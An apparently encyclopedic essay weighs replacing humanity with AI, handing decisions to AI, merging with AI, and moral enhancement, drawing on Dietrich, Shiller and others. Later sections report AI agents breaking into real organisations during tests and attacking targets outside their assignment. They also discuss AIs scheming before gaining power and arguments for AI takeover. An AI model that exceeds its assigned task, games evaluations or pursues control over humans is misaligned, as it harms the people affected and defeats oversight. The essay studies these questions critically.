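# Replacing humans with AI, merging with it, or becoming more moral ourselves

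## The three options, and what "more moral" means

Philosophers have proposed several remedies for human wrongdoing that involve artificial intelligence (AI), the most drastic of which is to replace humans with machines. Its defenders hold that people have moral limits that teaching will not remove, and that engineers could one day build machines without those limits. Eric Dietrich's *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2011) concludes that humanity should build such machines and then bring about its own extinction. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion because artificial beings could lead better lives. Other proposals would change humans rather than replace them. People might merge with AI systems, or they might become more moral without merging, through technology or older means such as upbringing, norms and law.

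Suppose a chemical plant leaks solvent into a river that supplies a town's drinking water. The manager knows about the leak, but reporting it would cost her the year's bonus, so she sends the regulator a false reading. Over the winter, some people in the town fall ill. Each proposal would change a different part of this story.

### Replacement, handoff, merger and moral enhancement

Replacement means that humanity ends, gradually or suddenly, and AI systems take its place. The plant would have no human manager, and eventually there would be no human town. Successors, artificial beings made to take humanity's place, would run whatever plants they needed, and their designers would have left out the self-interest that made the manager lie. This definition would cover a massacre, but Shiller pictures a much slower change in which human generations shrink until none remain. He does not claim that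 anyone may force this change on people now alive.

Handoff means transferring most high-stakes decisions to AI while humans go on living. An AI system would read the plant's sensors, order the repair and warn the town, and the manager would have no say in it. She would still be someone who would have lied if the decision had been hers. Machines end up in charge under both handoff and replacement, but under handoff the townspeople are still alive and could, at least in principle, take the decisions back.

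Merger joins a person and an AI so closely and lastingly that the two think or act as one system. One possible route is a brain-computer interface, a device that links the brain to a computer and reads signals from the brain or sends signals into it. If the manager only asks a chatbot about the reporting rules, the two have not merged, because the manager can close the window and lie anyway. Merger also does not guarantee any moral change. If the manager's AI half were good at forging sensor data, the merged manager would still lie and would be better at it.

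Moral improvement is any change for the better in people's moral judgement, motives or conduct, by whatever means. A frank talk with a colleague might produce it. Moral enhancement is moral improvement produced by technology that acts on the person. It is called biomedical moral enhancement when the technology is a drug, brain stimulation or genetic change. Another route to moral enhancement would be an AI moral adviser, a system that helps a person judge what is right or act on that judgement. Weekly inspections and heavy fines would not count, because they change the manager's situation without changing her. They can secure compliance, which means doing what morality requires for any reason, including fear of punishment.

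These categories can overlap. If a surgeon permanently implanted an AI moral adviser in the manager's brain, and it shaped her deliberation from within, that would be both merger and moral enhancement.

The literature uses "moral enhancement" more loosely. In their encyclopaedia entry *Moral enhancement*, Forsberg and Douglas count education programmes and counselling as means of moral enhancement, alongside drugs and genetic modification. They sort interventions by target (the trait or behaviour to change, such as a tendency to violence), by metric (the respect in which it should improve, such as how often a person does something impermissible) and by means. In *On defining moral enhancement*, Raus, Focquaert, Schermer and colleagues (2014) compared existing definitions and found that the choice of definition biases the debate. If the term covers schooling as well as brain surgery, the two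 seem to differ only in practical matters such as invasiveness and effectiveness. If it covers only interventions that succeed, nobody can object that moral enhancement might fail or backfire, because a failed intervention would not count as moral enhancement.

### Judgement, motives and conduct

Suppose that three companies with leaking plants each set out to make their managers more moral.

Ruth's company sends her on an ethics course. She used to think a false reading was harmless paperwork, but now she understands why it is wrong. She sends it anyway, as before, because she wants the bonus.

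Omar's company gives him a drug that deepens his concern for other people. He lies awake worrying about the families downstream. He has the tank flushed at night to get the solvent away from them quickly, but he gets the chemistry wrong and poisons more people than the leak would have.

Pavel's company installs a tamper-proof meter that alerts an inspector, without altering his mind. Pavel thinks the rules are silly and doesn't care about the town, but he reports every leak within the hour.

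Ruth has better judgement, Omar has better motives and Pavel has better conduct. The townspeople would rather live downstream of Pavel, which is one reason to care about conduct. But few people would call him the most moral of the three.

Ruth's condition is weakness of will, an old problem in philosophy. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2010) argues that ethical expertise is knowing the good and what is likely to bring it about, and that this knowledge doesn't make the expert any better at doing good. He explains this partly by lack of resolve, but also by the fact that people have many purposes at once, and being good is often not the one they are focused on.

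Omar fits the definition that opened much of the modern debate. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) writes that a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that she may reasonably expect to give her morally better future motives, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. Douglas says he is not claiming that such a person is more moral or will necessarily act more morally, and he allows that a good motive can do harm in unforeseen circumstances. An earlier fictional example of such harm appears in a Stanisław Lem story, first published in 1965 and retold in the *General introduction* to a study of the moral enhancement debate. Two well-meaning characters use a drug to spread feelings from person to person through a city, and the citizens end up slapping and kicking one another.

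Writers disagree most about Pavel. *On defining moral enhancement* places the possible results of an intervention in a grid, by whether the person then reflects differently and whether he acts differently. Pavel only acts differently, and Ruth only reflects differently. Omar is harder to place because the grid has no separate line for motives. To test the definitions, Raus and colleagues imagine a man who has molested a child and sees nothing wrong with it. Surgeons implant a chip against his will, and the chip stops him from doing it again. Writers who define moral enhancement by behaviour must count this as moral enhancement. Harris would call it control of behaviour, because the man understands right and wrong no better than before. The dispute is partly verbal, since someone can deny that the implant is moral enhancement and still think the surgery justified.

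Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson, two of the best-known advocates of biomedical moral enhancement, described a still more extreme case, the "God Machine". It monitors everyone's intentions and changes an intention to murder or rape before the person can act on it. They defend the machine for its effects but concede that it does not plausibly enhance the person whose mind it changes. *Rage against the authority machines*, a paper on the design of AI moral advisers, similarly argues that rewards, punishments and mere conformity to norms cannot by themselves make anyone a better moral agent.

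Better motives have a practical advantage over compliance because they can guide people when nobody is watching. If the inspector's budget runs out, Pavel will go back to doing whatever suits him. But conduct has the advantage that outsiders can count it. As Raus and colleagues point out, finding out whether a person's moral reflection has improved would require assessing the reflection itself, and nobody has a way to measure that.

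### How to measure the morality of a whole population

The argument for replacement is about humanity, so anyone making it needs a way to generalize from individual managers to everyone. Overall morality is how moral a whole population is on a stated measure, such as average character, the total of wrongs that people do, or the number and severity of the worst offenders. A population can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

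An invented town has 1,000 people. In a year, 990 of them each do 1 unit of harm, through small lies, careless driving and the like, and the other 10 each do 200 units. The total is 990 + 2,000 = 2,990 units, and 1% of the residents account for about two thirds of it. The council can fund only one of two policies. The first improves everyone's motives enough to cut each person's harm by 20%. The second stops 8 of the 10 serious offenders, say by arresting them, without improving anyone's character.

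| | No policy | Better motives for all | 8 offenders stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm in a year | 2,990 | 2,392 | 1,390 |
| Harm by an ordinary resident | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Residents who do 100 units or more | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Harm by the worst resident | 200 | 160 | 200 |
| Residents with better motives | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

Anyone who wants to minimize total harm will choose the arrests. Stopping three offenders would bring the total to 2,390, slightly below the total with better motives, and better motives would have to cut everyone's harm by about 54% to match eight arrests. Someone who cares about average character will choose better motives, since the arrests don't improve it. To apply the worst-offender measure, we must first decide whether to count the serious offenders, whose number the arrests reduce, or to measure the harm done by the worst of them, which better motives reduce.

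The figures also depend on the offenders' motives improving. Forsberg and Douglas report the objection that malevolent people are unlikely to choose moral enhancement. If only the 990 ordinary residents take part, the total falls to 2,792.

The result also depends on how harm is spread. If all 1,000 residents do 2.99 units each, the total is still 2,990, but stopping eight people removes only about 24 units, while a 20% cut across the town removes 598. In an argument that Harris sets out in order to criticise it, Persson and Savulescu reason that even a tiny fraction of humanity could kill millions with nuclear or biological weapons, which resembles the town with ten serious offenders. They have also pointed to climate change, where stopping a few people would not help much because, as Forsberg and Douglas put it, great harm comes from mundane failings dispersed across a large number of people.

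Average moral behavior can improve without any person becoming more moral. Raus and colleagues imagine a law under which clinics implant only embryos that lack a set of genes associated with antisocial personality disorder. The next generation might behave better on average, but no individual would have better motives than they would otherwise have had, because the law changes who is born. Similarly, if replacement raised the moral average, it would do so by substituting one population for another, and the manager of the leaking plant would be no more moral than before. Nor is it enough to judge replacement by total wrongs alone, because no one does wrong in an empty town, and extinction without successors would therefore score as well as extinction with perfect ones. A defender of replacement has to count something good as well as the wrongs, and both Dietrich and Shiller do.

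### Whose standard?

The town example started with an agreed set of harms to count, but real populations disagree about what counts as harm. For example, people disagree about whether to include eating meat or abortion.

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view, a whole society can be wrong about slavery, and becoming more moral means coming closer to the moral facts. Realists disagree about what those facts are, so a person can accept realism and still not know which changes to make.

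Relativists deny that there are universal moral truths. *Meta-ethics and AI* (Lu, 2026) defines relativism as the view that the truth of a moral judgement varies with the cultural, social or individual perspective of the person making it. On this view, "more moral" is incomplete unless we specify whose standards are meant, and a drug that makes people more moral by one culture's standards might make them less moral by another's.

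Pluralists hold that there are several basic values, such as welfare, fairness and liberty, and no single scale for weighing them against each other. A pluralist can agree with the realist that cruelty is wrong everywhere. But if a person becomes more just and less merciful, there may be no answer to whether she has improved overall.

Some proposals for improving people try to work around the disagreement. The philosopher David DeGrazia, whose view Forsberg and Douglas summarise, would keep to changes that any reasonable moral outlook accepts, such as less sadism and less prejudice against outsiders. G. Owen Schaefer and Savulescu would improve how people think about morality, for instance by making them more logical and open, and leave the conclusions to each person. Both proposals are sensible, but Forsberg and Douglas doubt how far they go, because it is much easier to agree on reducing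 impulsive violence than on how to treat animals or choose between present and future generations. Even a trait that everyone admires can be wrong for a particular person. Douglas notes that more sympathy would improve a callous man but might not improve someone already overwhelmed by it, and that a judge needs different motives from a parent.

People who build moral machines face all of this too. Lu argues that what is now called AI ethics is an extension of the designers' ethics, and sometimes the users'. Engineers choose the values and the training method, even when they cannot predict what the system will do in a given situation. Dietrich treats sympathy as central to morality and measures moral growth by how fully we grasp that others matter as we do. That is a substantive choice, and it leaves a lot undecided. A perfectly sympathetic machine in charge of the leaking plant would feel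 for both the sick townspeople and the workers who would lose their jobs in a shutdown, but it would still need a principle for weighing their interests.

Lu thinks that future AI systems might derive their own moral principles, intend to act on them and revise them, although in his view current language models do none of this. If such a system disagreed with humans, that would not prove relativism, since either side could be mistaken. But people would have only their present moral judgement to tell whether the machine's principles were better than their own or wrong. DeGrazia's narrow consensus would let them reject a sadistic machine, but it would help much less in checking a successor's beliefs about animals or about beings that do not yet exist. If successors replaced humans, they would decide those matters with no humans left to object.

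## The moral case for replacing humanity

Dietrich would leave those decisions to the successors. He has argued for replacement since 2001, and his argument has four steps:

1. People have a duty to become more moral than they are now.
2. Evolution limits how moral humans can become, and the limit is too low.
3. Engineers could build machines that keep what is good in humans and leave out what is bad.
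4. So people should build these machines and then bring about their own extinction.

### The duty to become more moral

Dietrich's account of moral growth starts with a child who enjoys pulling the wings off flies. As she grows up, she learns that other beings have fears and hopes and feel pain, as she does. The harder step is to see that, since she already thinks that she matters, others like her must matter too. Dietrich calls this step the Copernican turn, because the child removes herself from the centre of the universe, as Copernicus removed the Earth. He thinks the turn takes sympathy as well as reasoning. The manager of the leaking plant knows that the townspeople can suffer, but she cares more about her bonus.

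Societies also become more moral, but slowly. Dietrich points out that entire societies still considered slavery decent 150 years ago, and that people practise it today although every country has outlawed it.

He thinks that people are obliged to keep improving morally, though nobody has a duty to get better at mathematics. If people stay at their present level of morality, they will go on doing horrible things to each other and to animals, which they should not do. Dietrich's 2007 magazine article *After The Humans Are Gone* starts with the harm to other species. It cites the biologist E. O. Wilson's estimate that half of all species will be extinct within 100 years if humans go on destroying the biosphere at the current rate, and it compares humanity to an asteroid.

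Whether replacement fulfils this duty depends on whether it is a duty to improve oneself or to reduce harm. If each person has to become better, replacement doesn't fulfil it, because the manager would still be selfish when she died. If people have to reduce the harm in the world, machines might fulfil it, but so would anything else that reduced the harm, such as a tamper-proof meter on the tank. Dietrich needs a duty to reduce harm, because many philosophers hold that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. If evolution stops people from becoming good enough, they can't be obliged to become so, though they might still be obliged to build something that is.

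### The limit that evolution sets

Evolution favours whatever keeps a species going, whether or not it is kind. Dietrich accepts that evolution made people moral in some ways, but he claims that it also made them capable of ordinary wrongs such as lying, cheating, assault and discrimination, and that upbringing cannot remove this capacity. He leaves out Hitler, Pol Pot and others who did extraordinary evil, because he thinks science can't yet explain them. That is a big omission if a few people do most of the harm, as in the town with ten serious offenders. His evidence is three preferences that humans share with other animals: for kin, their own group and mating.

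Dietrich uses preference for kin to explain child abuse. He writes that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this with langurs, monkeys whose males kill a rival's infants when they take over a troop. He took the statistic from *Homicide* (1988), by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, who later reported that British stepfathers killed young children at more than 100 times the rate of genetic fathers. Gavin Nobes and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2019 with newer data and found a ratio of about 16. For stepfathers who lived with the child, the ratio fell to about 6 after adjusting for the men's ages, because young men are more dangerous to children and stepfathers tend to be younger. They found no extra risk for children over four. The effect remains, but it is much smaller than Dietrich had reason to think, and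 the great majority of stepfathers never kill anyone.

Dietrich traces racism to group selection. Groups whose members cooperated would have beaten groups whose members did not, and where groups competed, the same process would have bred hostility to outsiders. Biologists still argue about how much group selection contributed to human evolution. Dietrich also says that the groups a person hates are a historical accident, and this leaves a lot of room for change. Robert Kurzban, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides showed in 2001 how easily people can change the way they group others. They had participants follow an argument between two mixed-race teams and then asked them who had said what. When the teams wore different colours, participants confused team-mates with each other more often and people of the same race less often.

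Dietrich takes his evidence about mating from *A Natural History of Rape* (2000), by Randy Thornhill and Craig Palmer. He notes that most victims are young women, that most offenders are young men, and that rape occurs in every society and in many other animals. He concludes that rape is either an adaptation for mating or a by-product of such adaptations. Thornhill and Palmer disagreed about which it is. The biologists Jerry Coyne and Andrew Berry, who reviewed the book in *Nature*, pointed out that many victims are girls too young to conceive, which counts against an adaptation. The by-product claim is safer but much weaker, since almost everything people do, including playing chess, is a by-product of something that evolved.

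Evolution probably left people with some tendencies they would be better without. But Dietrich also has to show that people can't do much about them, and he offers little except the remark that education and good upbringing obviously don't work. In the 2007 article, he says that teaching would either fail or require draconian measures. His own example of slavery counts against him, because most societies went from accepting slavery to banning it within a few generations, far too fast for genes to explain the change. Historians also report long declines in some kinds of violence.

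### Machines with sympathy

Engineers building successors to humanity would have to give them human-level intelligence and concern for others. In 2007 Dietrich expected researchers to work out the algorithms behind the human mind and then delete at least some of the parts that make people behave abominably. They could also program the machines with humanity's best moral theories. But he admits that this would leave open whether morality depends on the results of an act or on the act itself. The leading theories differ on this, so the engineers would have to choose one, and two machines with different theories would sometimes do opposite things.

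The later version of the argument relies on sympathy instead. Sympathy is a feeling, so a sympathetic machine would have to be conscious. Dietrich admits that nobody knows what mechanisms produce consciousness, and that dualism, the view that the mind is something over and above matter, may be true. This doesn't worry him, because he thinks humans are machines made of meat, and they are conscious. He seems to mean that nature didn't have to add consciousness to intelligence as a separate part. He therefore thinks that whoever builds a machine with human-level intelligence will almost certainly get consciousness "for free", and that the same would hold for a robot cockroach.

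Humans show that a machine can be conscious, but they don't show that every machine with human-level intelligence would be. Aeroplanes fly without the feathers that birds use, and machines might likewise be intelligent without being conscious. AI systems now write software and prove theorems, but there is still no agreed test for whether any of them feels anything. This matters a great deal to Dietrich's argument, because successors that felt nothing might behave well, but they would have no sympathy, and nobody would be left to enjoy the art and science that he wants to preserve.

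Dietrich accepts that being conscious is not enough for sympathy. He says that sympathy comes from the Copernican turn, so a machine that grasped that others matter would feel for them and immediately extend its concern to everyone, which humans have failed to do in 200,000 years. But he has already said that people need sympathy to make the turn. If machines need it too, engineers can't give them sympathy by getting them to make the turn. Perhaps machines could make the turn without sympathy if they understood other beings well enough, but Dietrich himself rejects that idea when he mentions how many intelligent people are evil.

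Dietrich gives more attention to the worry that his machines would be good but dull. With a purely scientific outlook, they might never feel the awe that drives people to art and discovery. He answers that philosophy would keep them wondering, because they would find consciousness and free will as baffling as humans do.

### Shiller's argument from well-being

Shiller cares more about how well people's lives go than about how good people are. He assumes people will one day be able to create artificial minds that match natural ones in every morally relevant respect, so that artificial creatures could fall in love, feel joy and write novels. He also assumes it will be comparatively easy to keep human vices out of them. Evolution shaped humans for survival, not well-being, so they age, want things they can't have and treat each other cruelly, but designers could leave all of these traits out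 of artificial creatures.

Shiller doesn't try to prove that machines can be conscious. He suggests in a footnote that if artificial neurons can do everything natural neurons do, creatures built from them could act just as humans do. That would put people under considerable pressure to believe that such creatures have experiences too.

His moral premise is the Future Beneficence Principle, that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when they can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if their choice changes who will exist.

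The last clause deals with a famous puzzle. Suppose a country burns all its coal now and leaves behind a hotter, poorer world. The policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people alive two centuries later would never have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, the policy hasn't made any of them worse off, yet most people would say it was wrong. Shiller agrees, and infers that people should not accept a small gain that means much worse lives for future generations, whoever they turn out to be. He then argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept the Future Beneficence Principle. In both cases the choice decides which beings will exist, so it can only be between a future with more well-being and one with less. If people have a reason to give up a small gain to avoid the worse future, they also have a reason to make a small sacrifice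 to bring about the better one.

He adds that most big policies will do both good and harm in the far future. If people counted only the harm, they could hardly ever adopt such a policy.

The principle leads to replacement because resources are finite. Humans need food, land and energy, and they have turned much of the Earth's surface into farmland. Shiller thinks that once artificial creatures can have much better lives and use resources more efficiently, it would be kinder to make them than to make more humans. He compares this to Savulescu's principle that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one with the best expected life, and he sees no moral reason to exclude children made of silicon.

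Shiller rules out force and says that nobody has to die for the change. He adds that the last of the shrinking generations would have their artificial descendants for company. If every generation were half the size of the one before, the population would fall from about 8 billion to one in 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Shiller also doesn't want to bar anyone from having natural children. He calls replacement the good and decent thing to do but leaves open whether it is an obligation.

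These limits make the proposal far less alarming, but they also make extinction unlikely, since a single community that keeps having children can prevent it. And the principle only applies when it requires little sacrifice from the present generation. Many people care whether their families, languages and unfinished work will go on after them, so for them the end of humanity would be a very large loss, even if nobody suffered physically. Shiller treats this attachment as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race. But someone can want her language to survive without thinking that other languages are worth less.

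He does answer some objections directly. Some people say that struggle and imperfection give life depth. He replies that designers could build in exactly as much imperfection as is good for a creature, and that evolution is unlikely to have hit on the right amount by luck. Others value diversity, and he replies that artificial creatures could differ from each other far more than humans do. He also answers those who would rather perfect humans, but that reply belongs with the question of whether improving humans is enough.

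Shiller and Dietrich differ on what should happen to the rest of life on Earth. Dietrich wants successors who let it live in peace. Shiller finds it about as plausible that people should end all animal life, since wild animals suffer enormously and artificial creatures could use the resources better. A reader who cannot accept either conclusion may reject the premises, and Shiller allows that his argument may be a *reductio*, a proof that something in its assumptions is wrong.

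### Handing power to reflective AIs

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for handoff, but not for extinction. The name is a pseudonym for a utilitarian who wrote the essay as a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The essay argues that AIs could become more virtuous than people, because their makers have moral aims in mind and evolution had none, and also far more intelligent. They could also make decisions quickly enough to keep up with very rapid technological change.

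Bentham's Bulldog wants humanity replaced only by AIs that think carefully about moral questions and change their values in response to good arguments. Almost every past society made terrible moral mistakes, so it would be strange if the present one had made none. An AI that locked in today's values would preserve any mistakes in them, just as the ancient Egyptians would have preserved theirs by imposing their values on every later society. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that people now neglect the suffering of wild animals and will neglect digital minds, conscious beings that run on computers.

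The argument depends heavily on how much is at stake. In the best future that Bentham's Bulldog describes, AIs discover the correct values and organise the world around them. If there are no correct values, the AIs could work out a compromise. Suppose that, after ideal reflection, 50% of people would accept one theory about how to value future populations, 30% another and 20% a third. The AIs would then decide as a parliament would if each theory held that share of the seats. If humans stay in charge, Bentham's Bulldog expects the future to follow no moral plan at all. The guess is that such a future would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise, and that the compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of the best future. Multiplied together, these guesses imply that human control would waste more than 99% of the future's potential value. They are based mainly on the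 claim that people today rarely try to do the most good they can.

Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power to AIs yet. People would first need strong evidence that the AIs were not secretly scheming. The AIs would also have to be good at philosophy, willing to revise their values, consistent in their preferences and far more intelligent than humans, and they would have to prove themselves on smaller jobs, such as running a company. Current models don't qualify because they lack consistent preferences.

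Humans would lose much of their power to govern themselves. Bentham's Bulldog replies that democracy may be valuable only because it leads to good decisions, and that denying votes to billions of digital minds would disenfranchise far more beings. Humans could also strike a deal in which they control the solar system and the AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

Humans could take advice from AIs but keep the final say. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion. But people could check a machine's moral principles only against their own, while a chess game has a result that anyone can check. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AIs have become better at philosophy than the best humans. Their answers might show that the AIs argue well, but philosophers who argue well still disagree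 about ethics.

Readers who commented on the essay at Forethought raised two further problems. One pointed out that companies and governments can rewrite an AI's mind, so they could make it virtuous until people handed over power and then change it. Bentham's Bulldog answered that an AI under their influence presumably wouldn't be virtuous, but the reader was worried about changes made after the handover. Another reader asked why an AI that shares human values would ever adopt a morality that departs from them. If it did, it might want to take control whether or not people agreed. Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to be reversible through some legal process, which would work only as long as the AIs, or whoever controls them, kept obeying the law.

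### Other advocates of AI successors

The roboticist Hans Moravec thinks of intelligent machines as descendants. In *The Universal Robot*, he argues that humans pass on culture as well as genes, that culture already holds far more information than genes do, and that robots would let it continue without biological bodies. In *Mind Children*, he pictures a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but in a 1995 interview excerpted by Elon University, he says that robots will no more mean human extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents.

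Richard Sutton, a computer scientist, argues that succession is inevitable. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single body governs the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence operates, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain resources and power. Even if he is right that humans will lose their dominant position, that doesn't make it good, and Sutton himself says it could go well or badly. He thinks people may choose to see the machines as their offspring. Patel replied that Nazis were human too, and that nobody would feel comfortable giving them power just because they were human.

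According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton holds that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. That may be a reason to free them, but freeing them doesn't require humans to die out. Sutton also told Patel that any change should be voluntary.

In *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*, an episode of his interview series "Worthy Successor", Faggella asks which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future beyond humanity. One possible answer is that no AI deserves to yet.

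### How AI systems behave now

Dietrich and Shiller write about machines that don't exist. Bentham's Bulldog makes the bolder claim that AIs are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people. The evidence in the essay is mostly about what AIs say. Models generally give more reasonable answers to high-stakes questions than most people would, and they express more concern than most humans about locking in values too early. Bentham's Bulldog would generally prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents if Claude were coherent enough for the job.

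Other evidence suggests that AI systems answer people well. In 2023 John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare doctors' and ChatGPT's replies to medical questions from an online forum, without telling them who had written which. They preferred ChatGPT's reply in 79% of comparisons, and rated its replies as empathetic far more often than the doctors'. Chatbots also don't become short-tempered after working long hours, and they refuse many requests for help with crimes.

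The record is worse for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In August 2026 OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face, a real company, during a security test. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September the UK's AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of a new OpenAI model with some of its safeguards switched off. In a minority of runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked, and did so several times as often as an earlier model.

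These reports undermine the claim that AIs are already more moral, but they don't prove that AI agents behave worse than people. Most of the simulated runs contained no such attack, and nobody has put a comparable group of humans through the same tests. But a system that gives thoughtful answers about right and wrong may still break into a company's servers to finish a task. Ruth similarly understood after her ethics course why a false reading was wrong and sent it anyway. The rise from one OpenAI model to the next is also a reason not to assume that conduct will improve as intelligence does.

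The break-ins are also a problem for Dietrich's argument. The agents had no kin or tribe to protect and no desire to mate, yet they did things that would be crimes if people did them. So even if evolution explains much human wrongdoing, machines without an evolutionary past can do wrong for other reasons.

AI systems may also pick up human faults, because today's AI learns from human data (Sutton, 2026, *The future of AI*). Its training text contains lies, threats and prejudice as well as kindness and moral philosophy, and all of it comes from the evolved animals whose faults Dietrich wanted to leave behind. Sutton expects future systems to learn from their own experience instead. This could free them from some human faults, but it would also take away their main source of human morality.

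Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, thinks that evolution will shape machines too. Companies will copy the AI agents that succeed and drop those that fail. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its agent not to get caught. The competitor's agent has more options, so it will tend to do better, and over time agents like it will spread. Hendrycks proposes resisting this pressure with careful design, constraints on what agents may do and institutions that reward cooperation, so he doesn't regard selfish machines as unavoidable. But Shiller's assumption that vices will be easy to leave out now looks doubtful, because designers who know how to build a kinder machine may still lose customers to a competitor who sells a ruthless one.

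### Could humans and better machines coexist?

Even if engineers solved all these problems and built beings who were better than humans, it wouldn't follow that humans should disappear, just as a family has no duty to die out when a kinder and cleverer one moves in next door.

Dietrich says that once the machines exist, human life will be pointless at best and harmful at worst. But people don't have to be useful to have a claim to go on living and raising children. If people are harmful, that is a reason to stop the harm, which handoff could do by taking dangerous decisions away from them. The successors would also have a reason to keep humans, since they would have completed the Copernican turn and would therefore care about other beings. This is why Dietrich is confident that they wouldn't kill anyone.

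A better reply for Shiller is that every human uses resources that would support a being with a better life. To see how much this reply can prove, suppose there are 100 units of resources. A human needs 1 unit and has a life worth 60 points of well-being, while an artificial being needs half a unit and has a life worth 90 points.

| | Humans only | 10 humans kept | Successors only |
|---|---|---|---|
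| Humans | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Artificial beings | 0 | 180 | 200 |
| Total well-being | 6,000 | 16,800 | 18,000 |

Someone who cares only about the total will choose a world without humans. But nearly all of the gain comes from adding successors rather than from removing the last humans. Keeping 10 humans reduces the total by less than 7%. Shiller partly accepts this, since he says his proposal is compatible with keeping small human communities for the sake of diversity, but he thinks there would be no reason to keep more than a trivial number of humans.

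Even that holds only if the successors have to share the Earth with humans. Moravec expects machines to move production into space, which has far more resources, and to leave the Earth to humans as a subsidised nature preserve. Bentham's Bulldog would leave humans the whole solar system. If the invented world had 100,000 units of resources instead of 100, it could keep all 100 of its original humans and lose less than 0.1% of the total.

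Coexistence would have a moral drawback, because the humans on the preserve would go on wronging one another. The successors could prevent some of the worst crimes, but as long as there are human children, some adults will abuse them. This is already true of every generation, yet few people conclude that nobody should have children. That conclusion would be an argument for human extinction whether or not machines could replace humanity.

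## How a person could merge with AI

Someone who wants neither extinction nor life on a subsidised nature preserve may prefer to merge with AI. In the loosest form of merging, the manager of the chemical plant talks to an AI assistant all day and does little without asking it. If she came to rely on the assistant as she relies on her own memory, some philosophers would say it had become part of her mind. An implant would connect them more closely by carrying signals directly between her brain and the AI. Surgeons might one day gradually replace her brain tissue with artificial parts. The closest form is uploading, in which a computer runs a copy of her whole brain.

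Many people already live with the loosest form of merging, which can require little of them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in four games out of five. AlphaGo couldn't place the stones itself, so an employee of its maker, DeepMind, sat opposite Lee and put them where the program recommended. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, asks whether this employee had gained the ability to play better than Lee. In one sense he had, since he could now win. But he didn't have to understand the moves, and he would have had no chance without the program.

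### When a device counts as part of the mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind* that thinking can happen partly outside the head. In their best-known thought experiment, two people want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and goes there too.

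Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They see no reason why it should matter that the information is outside his body. More generally, they hold that when something outside the head does a job we would call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking.

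They don't count everything useful as part of the mind. In Nyholm's summary, the person and the device must affect each other, the device must help to govern behaviour as a mind does, and the person must become less capable without it. A chatbot meets these conditions for anyone who works with it all day, but so does a good secretary. Clark and Chalmers therefore list four further features of Otto's notebook:

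1. Otto always has it with him and rarely acts without consulting it where it is relevant.
2. He can get the information out without difficulty.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He accepted the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

For a heavy user, a chatbot on a phone has the first two features, except when the network fails or the subscription runs out. Trust is harder because chatbots still make things up, so a sensible user checks the important answers, as she would check what a stranger told her. If she stopped checking, she would merge with the chatbot more closely, but she would also believe more of its mistakes.

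Most of what a chatbot can say also fails the fourth condition, because the user has never thought of it. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether a belief needs this feature. Without it, though, the plant manager may already believe everything her chatbot would tell her about medieval Hungary, and that can't be right. An assistant that stores her own notes and reads them back to her is much closer to Otto's notebook, but the company that runs it could change the notes or withdraw the service overnight.

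Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two critics of the theory, reject even Otto's case. They argue that something can constantly affect a person's thinking without being part of it. This dispute makes little difference to anyone who wants to keep up with AI, because Otto can do the same things with his notebook whether or not we call it part of his mind.

### How a brain-computer interface works

A person with a brain implant can send commands to a computer without moving or speaking. When a neuron fires, it produces a small electrical spike, which the implant's electrodes can detect if they are close enough. Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, uses an implant with 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, according to Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts*. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that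 controls movement. Headsets can read brain activity through the scalp without surgery, but the signal is much blurrier.

Software then decodes the spikes by learning which patterns of firing go with which attempted movements. In a trial by the research group BrainGate, paralysed participants tried to move their fingers as if they were typing, and the software matched each attempt to a letter on a keyboard. A predictive language model then tidied up the text. The participants needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate the system, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026).

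The computer can use the decoded signals to move a cursor, type a word, speak in a synthetic voice or steer a robotic arm. The person sees or hears the result and corrects it, much as people do with a mouse.

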